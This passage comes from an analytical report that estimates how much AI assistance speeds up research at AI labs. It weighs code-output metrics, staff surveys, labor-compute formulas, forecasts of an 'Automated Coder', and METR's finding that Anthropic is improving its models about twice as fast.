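Kwa replies that an uplift below 2x would require very large effects from wordiness, low-value code or badly spent time. I think this is too strong. In the simplest version of the model, halving the eightfold rise would bring the uplift down to 2x, and two separate discounts of 1.4x would be enough to halve it. Neither discount would be surprising, given how little anyone has measured. Gains outside coding could make up the difference, and Anthropic's staff do report larger gains than Kwa infers, although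 their answers also have problems. The eightfold rise is good evidence that AI is making Anthropic's staff considerably more productive, but we can't tell from it whether the labor uplift is 1.6x or 3x.

### Other records

Several other kinds of record could narrow this range. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended that Anthropic report more evidence that could give early warning of faster progress. A record is useful for estimating a speedup only if it includes a period before AI made much difference. Code is unusually convenient because companies keep the full history of their codebases, so Anthropic can count its 2021 output the same way as its 2026 output.

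The same history contains every pull request, the unit of output in several of the company trials. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reports that pull requests merged per engineer per day rose by 67% as staff took up the tool. Anthropic calls this an incomplete measure but a close proxy for what engineering teams care about, and doesn't give dates for the increase. If the increase covers about the same period as the rise to 2.5x in lines of code, the average pull request became about 50% longer, which could mean wordier code or more ambitious changes. A series going back to 2021 would help to distinguish between these, but another company's numbers wouldn't, because teams differ widely in how much they put into one pull request.

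Pull requests and merged lines also count only what gets through review. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as people produce more code. If reviewers can't keep up, useful work may wait in a queue, uncounted. If they check less carefully, output rises but some of it will need fixing later.

Counting experiments would be closer to measuring research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got run, and that researchers try far more ideas with AI. But researchers presumably used to skip the ideas they thought least likely to work, so the additional experiments are probably worth less on average than the ones they would have run anyway.

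A lab may also run more experiments because it has more chips. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, so a lab could run many more experiments even if AI gave its researchers no help. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of more chips, we would need the lab's earlier figures for both experiments and chips, and some idea of how many experiments led to a change in the next model. We can't tell how much of this Anthropic has. It let METR examine internal evidence for its October 2026 assessment but redacted most of what METR found most informative.

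Time-use logs would supply β, the share of time people spent on coding before AI, which affects Kwa's answer more than σ does. They would also show whether people have since shifted toward coding or away from it. METR surveyed technical workers about how they divided their time, but did so in 2026, when most of them had used AI for over a year. A company that didn't record its staff's hours in 2023 might be able to roughly reconstruct time spent in meetings from calendars and chat messages, but probably couldn't distinguish an hour of coding from an hour of thinking.

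Agent transcripts, which log what people asked an AI agent to do and how it went, have far more detail. METR (2026) tested whether they could be a cheap alternative to uplift trials, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared those estimates with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

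These figures cover only tasks that people chose to do with Claude Code, including some they would never have done by hand. They therefore measure speed gains on new tasks, which are normally higher than the gain in value, and they leave out the rest of the working week. The time the tasks would have taken without AI is also a model's guess. To check it, METR would need records of how long its own staff spent on similar tasks before they had agents.

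Transcripts can also provide some evidence about research judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments in session transcripts where one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour. It gave its models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments where the researcher did badly. On 127 others where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The comparison between models is more informative than the comparison with people, and neither measures how much time better suggestions would save.

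Anthropic also tracked how people used Claude Code over seven months, during which the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half. A lab can use data like this to see how its staff's work changes from one model to the next. But these transcripts begin only when people start working with agents, so the comparison with people working alone has to come from another record that the lab was already keeping.

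## How much faster does research go when researchers work faster?

Anthropic staff's survey answers in April 2026 suggested that AI had made them four times as productive. Even if that were accurate, the company's research would speed up by less than 4x, because research also depends on chips for experiments. Its AI progress would speed up by even less, because that also depends on larger training runs. The size of each reduction is disputed, and estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of AI progress range from about 5x to about 40x.

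### From labor to research to progress

Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week. If its researchers start working four times as fast, they can prepare 400, but the chips can still run only 100. The lab still gains something, because it can run the 100 that look most informative. How much it gains depends on how well researchers can predict which experiments will be informative, and on how much better the best ones are than the rest.

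Greenblatt's formula, which Redwood Research published with his criticism of Anthropic's survey, puts the gain somewhere between nothing and fourfold:

research speedup = labor uplift^0.55 × compute growth^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so a lab with four times the labor and four times the experiment compute would do research four times as fast. If only labor quadruples, the compute factor is 1 and research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt thinks about two thirds of AI progress comes from research and one third from larger training runs. Only the research speeds up, so overall progress goes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

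We can also use the formula to find the labor uplift needed for a given speedup. To double the speed of research, a lab needs a labor uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x. To double overall progress, research has to go 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2, and that takes a labor uplift of about 5.3x. This is why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warn that a progress speedup of 1.7x is a much bigger deal than a labor uplift of 1.7x. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7x progress speedup would take a labor uplift of about 3.7x.

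Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent on labor | Research speedup from 4x labor | Progress speedup from 4x labor | Labor uplift that doubles research | Labor uplift that doubles progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.35x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.65x | 2.1x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

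So even if we knew the labor uplift was exactly 4x, AI progress might be a third faster or more than twice as fast.

The compute term depends on the baseline. If we compare a lab with the same lab without AI, both have the same chips and the term is 1. If we compare the lab with its own past, the term includes the chips it has bought since. At the threefold annual growth in computing power that Kwa estimates, those chips would multiply research speed by about 1.6 a year even without AI. In Kwa's example, a lab whose computing power grows eightfold in two years while its labor uplift reaches 3.5x would do research about 5.1 times as fast as before, but AI would account for a factor of only 2.

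AI agents also need chips, which the lab could otherwise use for experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). If agents took a fifth of the chips that would otherwise run experiments, a 4x labor uplift would speed up research by about 1.9x instead of 2.15x.

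### Why the estimates differ

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it observed. It had observed 4x, so this means about 40x. Greenblatt is very skeptical, because by his formula a labor uplift of 40x would make progress more than five times as fast. He also says that, as he understands it, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model would need about 8x. (The AI Futures Project is the group behind the AI 2027 scenario.)

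| Estimate | Labor uplift that doubles progress | Exponent on labor that would give this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5.3x | 0.55 |
| AI Futures model, as Greenblatt reads it | About 8x | 0.44 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40x | 0.25 |

The last column keeps Greenblatt's assumption that research accounts for two thirds of progress, but the estimates may differ on this too. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume half. Research would then have to go three times as fast to double progress, and the labor uplift that Greenblatt's formula requires would rise from 5.3x to 7.4x. This change alone would nearly close the gap with the AI Futures model, though the gap could have a different cause.

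It can't explain Anthropic's figure, which would still imply an exponent of about 0.3. Anthropic may believe that computing power matters that much, but it hasn't published its method. Greenblatt suggests another reading, that Anthropic expects progress to double when its survey reaches 40x, though the survey doesn't measure any well-defined kind of uplift. That is possible, but staff would have to overstate the value of their extra work by a factor of 7.5 for a survey answer of 40x to correspond to Greenblatt's 5.3x.

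### Where could the exponents come from?

Economists often estimate exponents like these from spending. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's exponent equals its share of the budget. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this method to get an exponent of 0.7 for labor, because wages make up about 70% of spending on research and development in general. AI labs spend a much larger share on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. These two figures cover nearly the whole range that Greenblatt finds plausible, but the second fits AI research better.

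However, a lab's payroll reflects the gain from adding researchers, while labor uplift means the same researchers working faster, which speeds up research more. Davidson and Houlden's model has a separate exponent for each. With their central values, four times as many researchers would make research about 1.5 times as fast, but the same researchers working four times as fast would double its speed. An exponent estimated from payroll is therefore probably too low for labor uplift.

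A formula with fixed exponents also assumes that labor and compute are neither close substitutes nor strict complements. Their elasticity of substitution, the measure used earlier for code and other work, is assumed to be 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, chips became much cheaper relative to staff. A lab that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by spending a larger share of its budget on chips, while a lab that needs both in fixed proportions should not. By this test, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes labor and compute good substitutes.

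In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the latest models a lab could afford, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. These experiments became more expensive relative to staff, even though chips became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, faster researchers don't speed up research unless they can also run more experiments.

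These results imply very different speedups for a lab with a 4x labor uplift and a fixed supply of chips. Suppose small changes in labor have the effect Greenblatt expects, and only the elasticity is in doubt. At an elasticity of 2.58, research goes about 2.5 times as fast, and at zero it doesn't speed up at all. An elasticity of 0.5 would give 1.7x. In that case, the research speedup could never exceed 2.2x, however fast the staff became, so the lab could not double its overall progress without more chips.

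Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and their staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees, such as salespeople. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this essentially means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. A year later, both worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which still describes the evidence as inconclusive. Some models avoid the problem by leaving out experiment compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does this but acknowledges that a shortage of it could hold back AI progress.

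A lab could learn much more by running experiments on its own teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and comparing how much progress they make. This would be expensive, but nobody would have to work without AI. Varying the amount of AI labor instead of human labor would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would have the usual problems of surveys, but managers at least have some experience of asking for more staff or chips.

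### Is computing power the bottleneck?

People who work at AI companies tend to think that AI progress would speed up much less than research labor grows, at least in extreme cases. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading companies. They imagined that AI had replaced every employee with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. This would give a company 900 times as much labor, but the researchers guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already waiting in a queue for chips.

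They disagreed about whether more thought could make up for a lack of chips. One argued that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so a lab that chose better could gain a lot. AI could also catch subtle mistakes, such as testing the wrong question, before they waste chip time.

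Small experiments might get around the limit, because they use little computing power and coding them is often most of the work. But some methods only work in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. A lab that tested it only on small models might have wrongly abandoned it.

According to Davidson and Houlden, five researchers whom the interviewers already knew guessed an average total speedup of 5x. When asked about each source of speedup separately, the same researchers gave answers that implied 14x.

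Davidson and Houlden report that researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, while Greenblatt's formula predicts a slowdown of about 65%. A 40% slowdown implies an exponent of only 0.22 for compute. If the two exponents still add up to 1, the exponent for labor is 0.78, which is above Greenblatt's range. It's strange that researchers who see compute as the main bottleneck expect to slow down so little with 90% less of it. Perhaps they were imagining a short period in which they could rely on earlier results.

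Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, have proposed a thought experiment that takes away labor instead. Suppose a lab keeps all its chips but has one-thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking at one-thirtieth the speed. A staff of 1,500 would become 50 people who each get about 12 days' work done in a year. Most of us would expect research at this lab to become very slow. If so, an equally large increase in labor might speed research up a lot.

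This doesn't follow if labor and compute are complements. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same assumptions as before, research would go 17 times slower if researchers worked 30 times more slowly, but only 2.1 times faster if they worked 30 times faster. For this to be true of labs today, they would have to be near the point where extra labor stops helping much. It would be a coincidence if they had reached it just as AI arrived, although labs choose how many people to hire and have an obvious reason to stop when more staff would add little. I think the thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that labor hardly matters, but a poor guide to the size of the speedup.

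The best argument that computing power won't be a hard limit is that AI may improve the choice of experiments as well as the speed of coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats choosing experiments, or research taste, as a separate skill from coding. Faster coding helps less and less once a lab is short of chips, but better research taste gets more out of each experiment. In TasteVal's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the chip time of the best human expert. Making all of a lab's experiments twice as informative would be like doubling its experiment compute. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would then go about 1.4 times as fast, even if nobody worked any faster.

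This benefit is easy to count twice, because a proper estimate of labor uplift already includes it. A survey that asks only how much time AI saves on tasks would miss it, however. Lifland adds that labs with plenty of AI labor could shift toward research that needs fewer chips. The AI Futures model leaves out this shift, which would make labor's exponent rise as labor became more abundant.

Research doesn't seem to have reached the limit yet. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic in the assessment it published in November 2026. This is some evidence against a limit close to the current pace, but it doesn't rule out a gradual loss like the one in Greenblatt's formula, which wouldn't look like a bottleneck.

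### Forecasting from today's uplift

These conversions matter for forecasts because faster research leads to better AI, which can speed up research further. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score that combines many benchmarks) would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. If AI went from no benefit to Anthropic's 4x over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is probably too high, and converting it into a research speedup of 2.15x lowers the gain per point to about 5%. But they expect the effect per point to be rising, so an average over the past may understate the current feedback.

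The AI Futures Project uses uplift more directly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made it their preferred way to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder". They define this as AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up those engineers, by subtracting 1 and assuming that the remainder grows exponentially. AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1x, so the remainder is AI's contribution.

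Their simple version needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses for them are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. With these guesses, AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

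An error in today's uplift changes this date, and more so when the uplift is small:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 1.04x | April 2030 |
| 1.5x | October 2028 |
| 2x | May 2028 |
| 4x | September 2027 |

The lowest and highest rows are from Kokotajlo's own evidence. The AI Futures Project reports that he treats 1.04x, from METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound, and that he also considered Anthropic's 4x and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI research labor in general. At 1.04x, AI adds 4% to the human-only baseline, compared with 100% at 2x, so its contribution would have to double almost five times to reach 2x.

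The doubling time is just as uncertain and comes largely from the same surveys. Anthropic's staff reported 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x about seven months later, so AI's contribution grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. But the September figure is a median from some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the April figure is a geometric mean from a different group. The forecasters lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo lengthens it further, to five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. With a 3.5-month doubling time, the Automated Coder would arrive in November 2027.

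The forecasters acknowledge that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argue that the growth rate is still right unless the exaggeration has been getting much worse. This is true if people always overstate AI's contribution (the speed above 1x) by the same factor. But suppose they overstate their total speed by a fifth, so that 1.25x is really 1.04x and 4x is really 3.33x. AI's contribution would then have grown 56-fold instead of 12-fold. Correcting this error would lower the estimate of today's uplift but raise the estimate of its growth rate, so the forecast could move either way.

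One reader made the more basic objection that a company would fire its engineers only if AI could work without them, and that a large speedup doesn't show it can. If AI did 95% of the coding and engineers did the last 5%, which AI couldn't do, the engineers might be 20 times as fast as before, but the company would have no working code without them.

The full AI Futures model also uses today's uplift and its growth rate, but it calculates how capable an Automated Coder has to be, and it accounts for changes in the supply of chips and researchers and for AI's own effect on the pace of research. The forecasters combined it with two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and were encouraged that all three gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for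 all three. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, except that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift figures.

Until this update, the model also assumed that AI progress was no faster than it would be with people working alone. The forecasters dropped this assumption because they believe AI is now speeding up progress noticeably. They also found that the assumption had made their forecasts too early. It led the model to underestimate how much research had gone into recent capability gains, and therefore how much more research the next gains would need.

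## Is a lab's progress faster than its own past?

Estimating the pace of AI progress from staff productivity requires several uncertain assumptions about labor and chips. A lab can avoid these assumptions by comparing how fast its models are improving now with how fast they improved before AI could help much. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed comparison of this kind.

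The method needs a score for every model on a single scale. Researchers fit a line to the scores from the earlier period and extend it to the present to estimate where the lab would be if its pace had not changed. They compare the slope of recent scores with the slope of the old line. If a lab's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, its progress is twice as fast.

Researchers need evidence beyond the scores to determine how much of that doubling to attribute to AI and how much to faster hiring, more chips or better training methods.

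### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR assessed Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, ending on October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

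METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. It could place these on the same timeline as the public models by dating each from the day it became available to most employees. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own central estimate, in the private version of its August risk report, was just below 2x, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the indicators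 in that report implied 1.97x.

Readers can check only a small part of this. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers go faster. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment, and any inspection between rivals would face the same difficulty.

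Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish, but the redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

### How reliable is the slope?

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

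An index like this has to estimate how capable the models are and how hard the benchmarks are at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Ability has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

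We can compare two slopes only if a point means the same at the top of the scale as it does lower down. Suppose a lab's models go from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 160 in the next, so progress appears to double. If the hardest benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, the last model might belong at 152, and progress would have sped up by only 1.2x. Nobody knows the right spacing. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about spacing or about which models to include.

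The newest models also answer nearly every question correctly on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes their ability harder to measure. By the formula above, going from 98% to 99% on a set of similar questions counts about as much as going from 90% to 95%, because both halve the errors. But a few faulty questions could easily account for the last percentage point.

The choice of baseline period matters too. Epoch AI publishes scores on its own index for Anthropic's released models. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose by 15.6 points, or 22.4 points a year. The table compares that pace with three earlier periods, using a straight line between the first and last model in each:

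| Earlier period | First and last model | Points a year | Acceleration since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.5 | 1.45x |
| February to September 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 2.6x |
| February 2024 to September 2025 | Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9 | 1.7x |

Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly for much of 2025, so a baseline that gives those months more weight makes the later acceleration look larger. METR recognized this problem in its own data. The end point also matters. If we had ended with Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, which came out 12 days later, the 1.7x in the last row would have been 1.3x. These lines are much cruder than METR's analysis, which used more models, but both rely on few data points.

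When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the acceleration fell to 1.4x. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains and mean that the true acceleration is below 1.9x. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing them would understate Anthropic's gains and 1.4x would be too low. The public evidence doesn't favor either explanation.

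### A jump or a faster climb?

A larger model can raise a lab's best score even if the lab's research is no faster. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of larger models, scored about 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the gain was equal to about five months of progress. The next model, Opus 4.7, belonged to the older family and scored within about a point of the old trend. At that stage, the public models could reasonably have suggested that Anthropic had made one jump and was otherwise progressing at its usual pace.

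The unreleased models make this less likely. By Mowshowitz's account, including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x, and the scores kept climbing quickly after the jump. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. If that is what happened, about 1.6x would be a better guide to Anthropic's continuing pace than 1.9x, because the jump from a larger model doesn't happen every year.

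The chart may also have fewer independent data points than it appears to. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. The post treats them as different versions of the same underlying models. Plotting a second version of a model makes the trend look better supported but adds little information about it.

Progress on benchmarks may also be faster than progress on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of real tasks that AI can do inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from benchmark scores. At a success rate of 80%, the predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A constant gap would matter little when comparing a lab with its own past, but Naam also finds that the length of real tasks AI could do at OpenAI grew much more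 slowly between June and October 2026 than the predictions did. OpenAI's results can't be used to measure Anthropic's speed, but they are a good reason not to read "twice as fast on well-specified tasks" as "twice as fast overall".

### The acceleration of 2024

AI progress had sped up once before, when AI could hardly have been the cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It found a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024, in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete.

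The likely cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Labs train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have since advanced the frontier by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

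Epoch AI tested this more carefully in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data from each of four measures and checked how well they predicted the later data. For three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning tasks with strict limits on the number of attempts, showed no acceleration. The three that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Labs also began to use more computing power to answer questions at about the same time, so Epoch AI could not fully separate the causes.

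METR's randomized trial found that AI was slowing experienced programmers down in early 2025, so AI assistance is unlikely to have nearly doubled the pace of progress the year before. A new training method alone can evidently double that pace.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began that year, applied this to METR's report after it came out. When we look at each lab separately, the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. On this view, each lab has had one doubling, at different times, and nobody needs AI assistance to explain the second any more than the first.

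If this explanation is right, OpenAI, which had already had its doubling, should not have sped up again in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores give some reason to doubt that. OpenAI's best score rose by about 13 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and then by about 21 points a year until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That looks like a second acceleration when AI agents were becoming useful. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed in July, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, and most of the apparent acceleration disappears if we count the months without a new best score.

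Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, thinks AI assistance contributed to the recent speedup, but he argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that some of it came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and not from more research effort. The less of the speedup we attribute to AI assistance, the more we have to attribute to easier progress. Neither explanation is reassuring about whether progress will keep accelerating, because either AI already helps research a great deal or each unit of research produces more progress than people thought.

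### What else changed at Anthropic?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's compute records, while outsiders have to estimate the figures. Compute growth could explain a change in slope only if that growth had sped up. If a lab's training runs grow threefold every year, that growth contributes equally to its progress in both periods, so the acceleration must come from something else.

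The same reasoning applies to hiring, which one Anthropic researcher told METR was probably the biggest factor. Steady growth in staff is part of the old trend, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if it outpaced that growth. In Greenblatt's model, doubling overall progress means making research about 2.5 times as fast. By Davidson and Houlden's central values, four times as many researchers make research only about 1.5 times as fast, so making it 2.5 times as fast would take more than 20 times as many researchers as the old trend would have supplied. A few exceptional hires who brought a new training method with them could have made a large difference, but a headcount wouldn't show it.

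Chips for experiments are a better candidate explanation for the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that when researchers become more productive, their lab has good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas on. When he accounts for this, his estimate of AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

Greenblatt's formula, in which research speed is labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives a similar answer. Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive and the company gives them 2.5 times as much experiment compute as the old trend would have. Research then goes 2.5 times as fast and overall progress doubles. Without the extra compute, research would go 2.5^0.55, or 1.66, times as fast and progress 1.44 times as fast, so the increase in labor alone would produce 44% of the acceleration.

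Whether to credit AI with the other 56% depends on the baseline. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, an Anthropic without AI would not have bought them, and AI is indirectly responsible for nearly all of the acceleration. If we instead compare Anthropic with a lab that has the same chips but no AI, we don't credit AI with the chips' contribution. Someone who wants to know how much AI has changed the pace of progress might prefer the first comparison, but the second is closer to what this report calls a speedup multiplier.

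METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule this out, because training runs and experiments are separate uses of chips. METR also didn't confirm how Anthropic divides its computing power. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew, partway through the project, a planned check of the split between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Why METR credits AI with most of it

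METR guesses that AI now causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes that the reasons for the estimate are redacted. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of AI's share, so METR was not simply repeating the company's view. The published report does include some of the evidence METR considered. Researchers described trying many more ideas with AI, and "signs of life" suggested that AI might soon make important contributions by itself. METR found that AI could not yet make such contributions in the most important parts of model training.

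The 80% refers to October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The dates fit this. The amount of code Anthropic's staff merged rose fastest in the first quarter of 2026, and most of them got Mythos Preview only in late February. If AI assistance had been the main cause from the start, we would expect progress to have sped up most after those dates.

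These two judgments are hard to combine. Suppose the pace doubled in late 2025 and has stayed at that level, and that other factors supplied 70% of the increase at first but only 20% a year later. The contribution of those factors must then have fallen by more than two thirds, while AI's contribution rose by just enough to make up the difference. This could happen if a new training method gave large gains that soon began to run out, but it would be something of a coincidence for the two changes to cancel out. Alternatively, the pace may have kept rising through 2026, in which case a single average slope for the whole year understates the pace in October.

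Another way to test the 80% is to ask how productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, research speed is the square root of labor uplift, so this would take an uplift of about 4x to 9x. Cotra adds that a lab that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, which Greenblatt's simple formula leaves out. Before AI helped much, steady growth in staff and chips was enough to make up for this. To stay at double the old pace, a lab needs ever more labor, and it can't hire people that quickly, so the uplift from AI must keep growing. She suggests it might have to be around 10x after several months at the faster pace.

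Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But staff answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Such surveys also tend to measure speed on tasks that people would not have done without AI. Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code that labor uplift was only about 2.5x in the second quarter of 2026. Uplift may have grown a lot since then, but probably not fourfold.

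Growth in experiment compute could resolve this conflict. In the calculation above, a 2.5x labor uplift is enough to double progress if chips also increase 2.5x, whereas Greenblatt's formula requires a 5.3x uplift if they don't. Kwa's estimate would then be compatible with METR's doubling, but not with the view that AI labor alone caused 80% of it.

The answer also affects the debate about bottlenecks. Davidson takes METR's result as proof that more labor can speed up research by about 2x without a shortage of chips preventing it, which rules out the most pessimistic economic models. That conclusion holds only if the extra speed came from labor. If Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips, the result is consistent with labor and compute being poor substitutes.

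### What does 80% of a doubling come to?

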